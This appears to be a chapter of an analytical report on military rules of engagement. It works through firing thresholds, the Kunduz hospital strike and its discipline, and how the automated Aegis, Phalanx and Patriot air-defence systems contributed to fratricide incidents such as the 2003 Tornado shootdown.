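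Senior officers disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was low enough to attack the ship even if it was climbing. He listed what the captain could not discount: the gun battle, the military airfield, the direct approach, the lack of identifying emissions, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time.

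Everything on Crowe's list was true. A machine that read the altitude correctly would have avoided the crew's most puzzling mistake, but if its rule had been built from that list, it would still have fired on the airliner. Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, let alone its pilot's intent.

### How often an alarm is right

Attacks are rare compared with harmless traffic, so most alarms from even a very good detector are false. Suppose that 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector raises an alarm for 99% of hostile contacts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, but they set off 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

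The Gulf had plenty of harmless air traffic in 1988, and Oman's air traffic control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. But American crews challenged only the aircraft that worried them. Of the 150 challenges they issued in the month before the shooting, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to airliners. A crew with that experience would naturally expect the next aircraft that didn't answer to be military.

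A military aircraft is not necessarily about to attack. F-14s had flown patrols from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on merchant shipping had been in February. Even if Flight 655 had been an F-14, Rogers would have needed evidence of what it was going to do. The battle with the gunboats was some evidence, since an aircraft might have been coming to help them. The right initial estimate of the probability of an attack was therefore higher that morning than on a quiet day, though nobody can say by how much.

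The marines in Beirut had the opposite problem. They received more than 100 warnings of car bombs between May and November 1983, few with useful detail, and grew used to nothing happening.

More evidence helps if it is independent. If a second detector of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, also raises an alarm, the probability that the contact is hostile rises from 9% to about 91%. If the second detector merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 9%. Three other members of the Vincennes's crew supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

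*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a similar error on land. In August 2009 Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong place, wounding two Rangers. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. The inputs may well have been less independent than they seemed, since men who have just heard that the enemy is near tend to assume that movement is the enemy's.

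Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have helped him. He opposes letting it decide in close ground combat, because he argues that computation cannot supply the judgement needed to tell a child at play from one planting a bomb. His own story is weak evidence for that, since the judgement that failed was human. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is less clutter, such as over the open ocean or in structured airspace. But structured airspace can be cluttered too. Flight 655 was in its assigned airway, a few miles from a gunfight.

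### The threshold for firing

How likely an attack must be before firing makes sense depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a contact is about to attack, C_wrong the cost of shooting someone harmless, and C_miss the cost of letting an attack through. If the captain fires, he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If he holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

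(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss.

Adding p × C_wrong to both sides gives C_wrong < p × (C_wrong + C_miss), and therefore

**p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).**

If both mistakes are equally bad, the captain should fire when an attack is more likely than not. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as firing by mistake, the threshold drops to 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The single alarm in the earlier example is right 9.0% of the time, just below that threshold.

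As a crude illustration, suppose a missed air attack would kill 37 people, as on the Stark. If a wrongful shot would kill only the pilot of a single-seat fighter, the threshold for firing is 1/38, or less than 3%. If the contact is an airliner carrying 290 people, like Flight 655, the threshold is 290/327, or 89%. Calling Flight 655 an F-14 therefore made an attack seem more likely and a mistaken shot seem less deadly. On this calculation, the threshold would have been higher without that label, because an unidentified aircraft might be full of passengers. This is a reason to doubt Crowe's argument that the captain would still have had to treat the contact in the same way, as "unidentified assumed hostile".

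Rules of engagement in effect set how certain a soldier must be of an attack before firing, though governments do not write that threshold as a number. The Cole's sentry heard the rule as "No shooting unless we're shot at", which puts the threshold close to certainty. An instruction not to absorb a first attack lowers it. The Blue Card decided one situation in advance by treating anyone who breached an embassy barrier as dangerous enough to shoot.

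Rules can also change the estimated probability that a contact is about to attack. In 1988, ships in the Gulf had orders to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which replaced the base rate with a presumption of hostility. Crist later ordered a correction. Guidance from 1986 warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. There was reason for the warning, but a crew that took it seriously would have found it hard to rule out any craft as a threat, because normal behaviour was no longer strong evidence that a craft was harmless.

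A warning requires far less evidence of an attack than opening fire does, because locking a radar on to a friendly aircraft by mistake or calling a crew to its weapons for nothing does little harm. On the evidence the Stark's officers had early in the encounter, shooting down the Mirage would have been hard to defend, but both of these steps were worth taking even if an attack was very unlikely.

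The formula can recommend shooting at a 3% chance of attack, but citing it would do little to justify that decision to an inquiry. The rules require the captain to judge that force is imminent, which sets a minimum likelihood of attack regardless of how the possible harms are weighed. The formula also considers only firing or holding fire, when the captain can often wait and learn more. Rogers could wait only until the aircraft came so close that his missiles would have had too little room to stop it.

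### When nobody is aboard

Self-defence usually means that people protect themselves and one another. A soldier may shoot on doubtful evidence because waiting could get him killed. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that robots can be held to greater restraint because they have no lives to lose. A commander can have a robot hold fire until the evidence is better and accept that he will sometimes lose the robot. Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software to block lethal actions that a machine's encoded rules do not permit.

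Arkin's argument implies a lower C_miss in the formula, which raises the threshold. The table below assigns a loss of 1 to a wrongful shot and uses the detector from the earlier example.

| Cost of a missed attack | Fire when p exceeds | Independent alarms needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 3 |

A machine whose loss is acceptable can wait longer before firing. When the missiles hit Flight 655, the aircraft was eight nautical miles from the Vincennes and about 75 seconds from passing the ship. An uncrewed vessel sailing alone could have held its fire until it was clear whether the aircraft was attacking.

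But the machine may be guarding someone. Phalanx has no crew, but a missile that gets past it can kill the crew of the ship. The sentry in Beirut was in a similar position, because the truck was heading for the building behind him, where about 350 people lived and worked. A robot at his post would have had no more reason to wait than he had. Arkin's argument for waiting holds for a machine whose loss harms nobody, so it doesn't apply to most weapons that defend ships and bases.

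The machine may also be valuable, or contain equipment that its owner does not want an enemy to examine. An opponent who learns that it always waits can take it. In August 2022 an Iranian ship towed an American uncrewed surveillance boat in the Gulf, and released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived.

The American rules can allow force in such a case. The *Rules of Engagement* chapter defines a hostile act to include an attack on designated property, and force used directly to impede a mission, including the recovery of vital government property. Neither requires anyone to be aboard. An ally whose government does not allow deadly force to protect property might have to let the boat go.

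States have objected to attacks on their uncrewed craft without treating those attacks like attacks on people. When a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater glider near the Philippines in December 2016, the United States said it had the same immunity as other state vessels and demanded the glider back. China returned it within a week. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, claiming it had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

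Lawyers disagree about whether destroying a drone is an "armed attack", which under the UN Charter gives a state the right to defend itself by force. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, and the loss of a drone with no casualties may not qualify. The United States does not accept a minimum level of gravity. On either view, a state that responds may use only necessary and proportionate force.

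What is at risk if an uncrewed boat fails to recognize an attack can change during a voyage. While the boat escorts a tanker, the tanker's crew could be killed, but when it returns alone, only the boat could be lost. A captain would know that the risk had changed, but on an uncrewed boat somebody has to raise the threshold for firing once the tanker is safe.

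## How people are trained in the rules and held to them

Soldiers receive rules of engagement as orders, and under American military law disobeying a lawful order is a crime. A court martial can therefore convict a soldier for breaking a rule even if he stayed within the law of war. Soldiers may presume that an order to carry out a military duty is lawful, but they must refuse one that is obviously illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

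Soldiers need to recognise the situation a rule was written for in order to follow it, so armed forces rehearse such situations. In scenario training, soldiers man a mock checkpoint, an actor drives at it without stopping, and an instructor goes through their decisions with them afterwards. Soldiers may still fail when they are tired. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a study by Terry and McQuinn for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College in which instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts, and many complied. The cadets were shocked when they heard the recordings, and said the exercise had taught them more than any other about the need for a moral compass.

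Lawyers at headquarters review plans and advise commanders but are rarely beside the person who fires. They also teach the rules. Australian and Philippine soldiers generally gave poor ratings to training by military legal officers, whom they saw as generalists without combat experience.

American forces must report suspected violations of the law of war up the chain of command, and a commander can then order an inquiry. The inquiry establishes facts and recommends action but cannot convict anyone. The commander may send a case towards a court martial or choose an administrative penalty, such as a reprimand or removal from command. Administrative penalties require less proof but can still end a career.

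### Kunduz, 2015

On 28 September 2015 the Taliban captured the Afghan city of Kunduz. American special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and occupied the police chief's compound, expecting to stay for 24 hours. They were still there on the night of 2 October, after almost four days of fighting with little rest. Another Afghan unit planned to clear the Afghan intelligence service's compound nearby, which the Americans believed the Taliban held. An AC-130U gunship, which circles its target and fires from the side, came to support them, but its crew destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders).

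U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) sets out the chain of errors:

1. The crew took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing. Headquarters emailed them the list of places they must not strike, which included the hospital, but the aircraft's communications failed and the email never arrived. Nobody at headquarters checked.
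2. Over Kunduz, the crew took defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made it harder to locate targets precisely. The coordinates they received for the intelligence compound led to an empty field. They looked for a building nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres away.
3. They asked whether this large compound was the target. The controller who relayed the ground commander's orders said yes about 15 seconds later. Neither he nor the commander could see the compound, and the crew did not give them its coordinates.
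4. The crew reported nine men there. The controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the men were hostile.
5. The aircraft moved back over the city, and the original coordinates now led to the correct compound. The crew asked for a description. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which fitted the hospital well enough for the crew to return to it.
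6. The controller asked them to "soften the target" for the Afghan troops. When the crew asked which rule of engagement authorised the strike, he said self-defence.

The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes, opened fire at 2.08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. From 2.19, Doctors Without Borders staff telephoned American officials to say that the hospital was under attack. One headquarters called the crew to ask about their target but did not order them to stop, and they kept firing for another eight minutes. At least 35 people in the American and NATO commands had received the hospital's location before the strike. The investigators counted 30 dead, but Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

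The investigators found violations of several rules, as well as of the law of armed conflict.

| What the rules or the law required | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only the head of US Central Command could declare a group hostile | The ground commander declared the nine men hostile, relying on Afghan reports |
| Attackers had to identify the target positively | Neither the commander nor the crew had identified anyone committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent |
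| Defending Afghan troops required a threat to them | The commander said that he believed enemy fire had halted an Afghan convoy. The gunship's sensors showed the convoy about 9 km from where he placed it, and not under attack |
| Only the commander of the NATO mission could approve fire to prepare for an assault | The ground commander ordered it himself |
| Attackers had to take feasible precautions | The crew had the time and fuel to check the target further, but did not |

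The crew had doubts. One member complained that the controller was "being very vague", and the crew asked for clarification at least six times. But the answers all relied on the same Afghan description, so each confirmation added little to the one before. A better check would have been to compare the coordinates of the building in their sights with those they had received, or with the no-strike list.

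### What penalties followed

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to investigate the strike. More than a dozen specialists helped them, and they interviewed over 65 witnesses. A military lawyer then reviewed whether the evidence supported their findings. Campbell decided which findings to approve, even though his headquarters was among those that had received the hospital's location. He accepted the answers to the questions he had set but rejected most of the general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. He also replaced the recommendations with his own.

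CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for Afghanistan, reported that the inquiry had identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. Campbell dealt with 12 of them. The penalties included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Five people had to leave Afghanistan. Commanders in the United States issued further reprimands and sent three aircrew before boards to decide whether they could keep flying. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed.

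The investigators had nevertheless found that the ground commander "willfully violated" the rules of engagement, and Campbell approved that finding. The two conclusions are compatible because an officer can knowingly exceed his authority without knowing that the building is a hospital. CENTCOM said that the strike was not a war crime because the label is typically reserved for intentional acts. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) describes that position as at odds with some interpretations of international law. MSF said in a statement quoted by Noema that the lack of meaningful accountability was unlikely to deter future violations.

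Campbell also had more than 9,000 personnel retrained in the rules, and aircraft now have the no-strike database loaded before take-off. Preloading probably does more than the retraining to prevent a repetition, because the crew knew enough about the rules to ask which one applied but did not know they were looking at a hospital.

### What soldiers say about themselves

Inquiries cover only the incidents that come to light, so researchers also survey soldiers to learn how they behave more generally. The best-known survey is the US Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), the first in its series to include questions on battlefield ethics. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to ReliefWeb.

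| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would not report a team member for mistreating a civilian or needlessly destroying civilian property | About half | About two-thirds |

The figures on respect come from the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, those on torture from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and those on reporting from Dawn's *More Iraq deployment means more mental illness*. About 10% of the troops also said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily.

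Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, uses this survey to argue that robots could behave better than soldiers, since a robot feels no anger and has no friends to avenge or protect. The survey is good evidence that the duty to report is weak where it depends on soldiers informing on one another. It is weaker evidence of how often soldiers break the rules, because people may conceal an offence even in an anonymous questionnaire, and the 10% figure combines harm to people with damage to property. Soldiers' answers about whether they would allow torture or report a friend may also differ from what they actually do.

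The survey also did not compare soldiers with machines. Its questions were mainly about ill will and loyalty, which had little to do with the Kunduz and Vincennes disasters. In both cases the crews misidentified their targets, and a machine without anger could do the same.

The ICRC study examined what changes soldiers' minds. Andrew Bell, who led its research on state armed forces, studied 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In one experiment, he asked Australians whether they would advise their commander to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, which would probably kill civilians. Some received no further information. Others read that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both. Officers' support fell most when they read both, and officers responded more than other ranks to the legal officer's view and to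 the unit's. In another experiment, Bell varied the share of comrades who opposed an operation and found that increasing it beyond half made progressively less difference. Soldiers in both armies said that the threat of punishment under military law influenced them strongly, but less than informal norms and "army values" did.

Bell varied the information, so the experiments can show that it caused the change in the answers, but not that an officer would answer the same way with his own men under fire.

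Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, looked for evidence closer to actual conduct. He first surveyed 1,126 American officer trainees in three programmes, some at the start of their training and some at the end. New trainees in all three were ambivalent about risking their own unit to spare civilians, or put the unit first. By the end, cadets at West Point, the four-year military academy, who receive the most instruction in the law and ethics of war, put civilians first. Views had changed little or not at all in the two less intensive programmes, and had not changed in a comparison group of civilian students.

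Bell then asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their leaders. They reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more often than other officers, but were no stricter about rules in general. Units also gave civilian protection higher priority when their leaders stressed it, even after Bell allowed for factors such as enemy threat and morale. But each veteran rated both the leader and the unit, so veterans proud of their old units may have rated both generously. A stronger test would compare officers' training with independent records of civilian harm.

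### Do tighter rules cost soldiers' lives?

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who had just taken command in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that restricted air strikes and artillery fire on houses. He argued that killing civilians would lose the war. The directive still let troops call for these strikes in self-defence if they had no other effective option. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan was already counting civilian deaths, so deaths before and after the directive can be roughly compared. The American figures below are approximate.

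| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Civilians killed by all sides | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |
| American troops who died | 155 | 315 | 500 |
| American troops in the country at the end of the year | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |

Deaths caused by government and international forces fell by 47% in two years, while the war grew and the Taliban killed more people. The directive probably contributed, though it was in force for only half of 2009, and earlier commanders had issued guidance on avoiding civilian casualties.

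Many soldiers and politicians argue that such restrictions get troops killed, because an enemy who knows the rules can shelter among civilians while troops wait for help. Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, takes this view. In February 2025 he replaced senior military lawyers, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. That September he told generals there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". In March 2026, at a briefing on the war with Iran, he promised "no stupid rules of engagement".

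American deaths in Afghanistan roughly trebled after 2008, but so did the number of troops, leaving about five deaths per thousand troops in each year. The rate probably rose a little when measured against the average number of troops present during the year, but many of the new troops went to Helmand and Kandahar, where the fighting was worst. The totals therefore do not show that the directive made the war much more dangerous for American troops, though they also do not rule out that some men died for lack of an air strike.

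In September 2009, insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers at Ganjgal, a village in eastern Afghanistan. The advisers called repeatedly for artillery, but their calls went largely unanswered. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later. A reporter travelling with them wrote that officers had cited the new rules, while military investigators blamed poor leadership in the battalion's command post. Both accounts may be right, since the directive allowed fire in self-defence and the officers may have treated it as stricter than it was. In 2010 McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, kept the main restrictions but forbade subordinates to tighten them without his approval.

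Loose rules can also endanger troops. Terry and McQuinn cite a survey experiment in Afghanistan that found that harm to civilians by international forces increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for international forces. More support for the enemy may eventually lead to more attacks, though the experiment measured only attitudes. At Kunduz, the commander stretched the self-defence rule to cover an assault that protected nobody, because the convoy was not under attack.

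Hegseth's argument is most persuasive when troops are already under fire and a superior far away must approve their request for help. It is much weaker against restrictions on planned attacks, where soldiers can usually wait.

### What carries over to a machine

Some methods of controlling soldiers have counterparts for machines. Engineers can train or adjust a system on rehearsed scenarios and install the correction in every copy, whereas Campbell had to retrain 9,000 people. A machine can also keep a log, which helps when troops are reluctant to report comrades, as MHAT IV found. At Kunduz, the gunship's recordings contradicted the ground commander's account of the convoy without a comrade having to inform on him. Somebody still has to read the log and be willing to act on it. Commanders can withdraw a faulty weapon from service, much as they sent three aircrew before a board, but if the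 fault lies in shared software, they may have to withdraw every copy.

A machine cannot fear punishment because it has no career or liberty to lose, so punishment can influence only the people who build, approve and use it. Its lack of conscience matters more, if the soldiers in the ICRC study are right that values influence them more than penalties do. Without a conscience, a machine would not refuse an order for being wrong, though it also would not join in a friend's crime out of loyalty.

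Designers can partly replace a person's ability to ask for clarification by making a machine stop and query its operator when, for example, the coordinates and the picture disagree. That check might have saved the hospital, but designers have to anticipate the disagreement. The crew member who called the controller vague had noticed that the order itself was unclear, and no coordinate check would have caught that.

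## Rules set in advance in air and missile defence

Armed forces have let machines fire under pre-set rules for decades, mostly at missiles and aircraft. In the 1980s the US Army introduced the Patriot air-defence system and the Navy introduced Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes. Both have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the American defence think tank CNAS. In these modes the system can fire without the operators' approval, though they can stop a shot.

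Rules for air and missile defence are set in advance mainly because there is so little time to decide during an attack. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 15 nautical miles away. At 540 knots, the missile covers that distance in 100 seconds. In that time the crew has to notice it, identify it and fire, and the interceptor has to reach it. If several missiles arrive together, the crew cannot go through these steps for each one.

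The targets in air and missile defence are mostly objects rather than people. A missile has nobody aboard and cannot surrender, and missiles rarely fly at a warship except in an attack. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) describes highly automated weapons as generally limited to defence against other machines, in places such as the sea and air where civilians face little risk. Aircraft are the main difficulty, because they carry people and can look like missiles on radar.

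### Weapons control status

A commander tells air-defence units which aircraft they may fire on by setting a weapons control status.

| Status | Friendly aircraft | Unidentified aircraft | Hostile aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tight | No | No | Yes |
| Hold | No | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Only in self-defence or on a formal order |

The only difference between "free" and "tight" is that "free" permits shooting at unidentified aircraft by default and "tight" prohibits it. A commander might order "free" where only the enemy is flying and "tight" where friendly aircraft are returning. The commander can also set different statuses for missiles and aircraft.

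Even under "tight", a crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft that somebody has labelled hostile. Units keep their right of self-defence under every status, so a crew that mistakes an aircraft for an incoming missile may still fire.

"Weapons hold" is easy to confuse with "hold fire", an emergency order to stop an engagement, if necessary by destroying the interceptor in flight. After the order "cease fire", crews stop shooting but let missiles already in the air continue.

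### How Aegis gets from a track to a launch

An engagement by an Aegis ship goes through these steps:

1. The radar receives repeated echoes from an object, and the system joins them into a track with a position, height, speed and heading.
2. The ship sends a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. This is identification friend or foe (IFF). Friendly aircraft also report their positions over a data network called Link 16, and sailors add what they know from flight schedules and radio calls.
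3. The crew, or a rule that they have loaded, labels the track as friendly, hostile or unknown, for example.
4. The system compares the track with the active doctrine statements. These are if-then instructions that the crew loads in advance, and they can raise an alert, label a track or start an engagement.
5. The system either waits for a sailor or fires, depending on the mode.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on American policy for autonomous weapons, describes four modes in his book *Army of None*.

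| Mode | What the system does | What a sailor must do before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Direct the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit the target | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Take an action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Carries out the whole engagement | Nothing |

Despite its name, Auto SM needs a person to act before a missile leaves the ship. Only Auto-Special turns a doctrine statement into an order to fire. The captain decides which statements to activate and when, and the crew can break off an engagement or use a switch to block all launches. These controls help only if somebody realises in time that the target is wrong.

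### An illustrative doctrine statement

Navies keep their real doctrine statements secret. This one is invented, and so are its numbers:

A ship's air defence system might, for example, be set in advance to fire two missiles at any track that is within 10 nautical miles of the ship, is below 3,000 feet, is faster than 250 knots, is on a course that will bring it within 1 nautical mile of the ship, and has no friendly identification.

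Suppose a cruiser has this statement active in Auto-Special while sailing close to an aircraft carrier. It is tracking two objects, a cruise missile and a Navy jet with a broken transponder, which is coming in to land on the carrier.

| Condition | Cruise missile | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 9 nautical miles | 9 nautical miles |
| Height | 100 feet | 1,500 feet |
| Speed | 540 knots | 300 knots |
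| Closest approach | 0 nautical miles | 0.5 nautical miles |
| Friendly identification | None | None |
| Result | Fire | Fire |

The missile would have hit the cruiser in a minute, so the preset rule saved the ship. Under the same rule, the system also fired an interceptor at one of the Navy's own jets, with two aircrew aboard. In both cases every reading was accurate and the software worked as designed. If the interceptor averages 1,800 knots, it reaches the jet in about 15 seconds, so the crew has that long to recognise the mistake.

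The crew could protect the jet by tightening the statement, but each change has a drawback. If they lower the height limit to 500 feet, the statement excludes a missile that approaches high and then dives. If they raise the minimum speed to 450 knots, it excludes slower missiles and some attacking aircraft. If they require a positive hostile identification, as "tight" does for aircraft, somebody has to work out how the system will recognise a hostile missile.

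They could also switch to Semi-Auto so that a sailor approves each shot. That would help if the sailor knew something the statement didn't take into account, such as when the jet was due back, but a sailor who sees only the same five readings has little reason to hold fire.

### Phalanx

Phalanx, a 20 mm gun with its own radar, has even less time. It reaches only about a mile, and a missile at 540 knots covers a nautical mile in less than seven seconds. In automatic mode, it assesses targets by their speed and path and does not use IFF.

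Two accidents show what such a simple target profile can include. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. In June 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target for the ship. The crew ejected. An officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear, so the accident resulted from his error as well as the gun's targeting.

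But the gun can also save a ship. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

### The Tornado, March 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down one of two British Tornado bombers returning to their base in Kuwait, killing its two crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

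The battery was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

The crew's rules of engagement allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had acted within the rules. But in practice the target profile in the computer determined what counted as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered the many types in use worldwide, and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter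 and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also judged that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to prevent the mistake.

A working IFF would still have saved the Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any interrogation during the mission. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The missing codes mattered only if part of the transponder was still running, because a total power failure would have disabled Mode 1 too.

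The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, in which the Tornado would probably have looked like a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return, but the route's planners had not allowed for the Patriot batteries.

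The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In this case, the rule failed before anyone in the battery made a decision, and bad data then removed the check that should have caught the error. The Army had taught the crew not to be sceptical, and a more sceptical crew might have waited.

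### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this precaution went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's study of the shootdowns.

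On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

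Central Command instead found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In Hawley's version, the launch crew may not have known they had engaged a jet. Tighter criteria might have saved the jet if its own flight resembled a missile's, but if interference created the track, the engineers also had to stop the radars from producing false tracks.

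According to Hawley, the data failed and then the officer misunderstood the system. The system followed its rule, since it had a missile track and a launcher at ready. But its designers had given "ready" a meaning in automatic mode that an officer under pressure could easily forget. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents, argues that confusing controls are common when developers get feedback from operators only in the last stages of testing.

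An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the board knew the outcome and the officer had acted as the Army had trained him to.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then withdrew their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request approval, so the restriction effectively ended Patriot's role in the war, though no more missiles came.

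### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Defense Secretary, assessed Patriot's whole record in the invasion and found that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

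Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, so about 99.995% of sorties were safe from it. Yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The same arithmetic applies to the detector that watches mostly harmless contacts. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of possible observations of a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a death.

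The board considered Patriot's largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, and asked for operators to have more control. It also found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An American pilot also misidentified a friendly force, firing on a Patriot battery he took for an enemy one.

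### Why crews over-rely on the system

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there are far more aircraft to misidentify. When it entered service in 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use the automatic mode. They used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else. The war left the Army overconfident, in Hawley's view, and it then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

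A crew that has watched a system work correctly for months has less reason to check it and fewer chances to practise taking over. When something unusual happens, operators have about a minute to understand it. The Army general who asked for the laboratory's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Automation can therefore increase the training a crew needs, since they have to know how to fight and how the software is likely to fail. Hawley regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require of the operator.

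CNAS is more optimistic, and correctly points out that the Patriot and Aegis equipment can revert quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. But in 2003 people at the consoles had the power to stop both engagements and did not. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the argument, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system.

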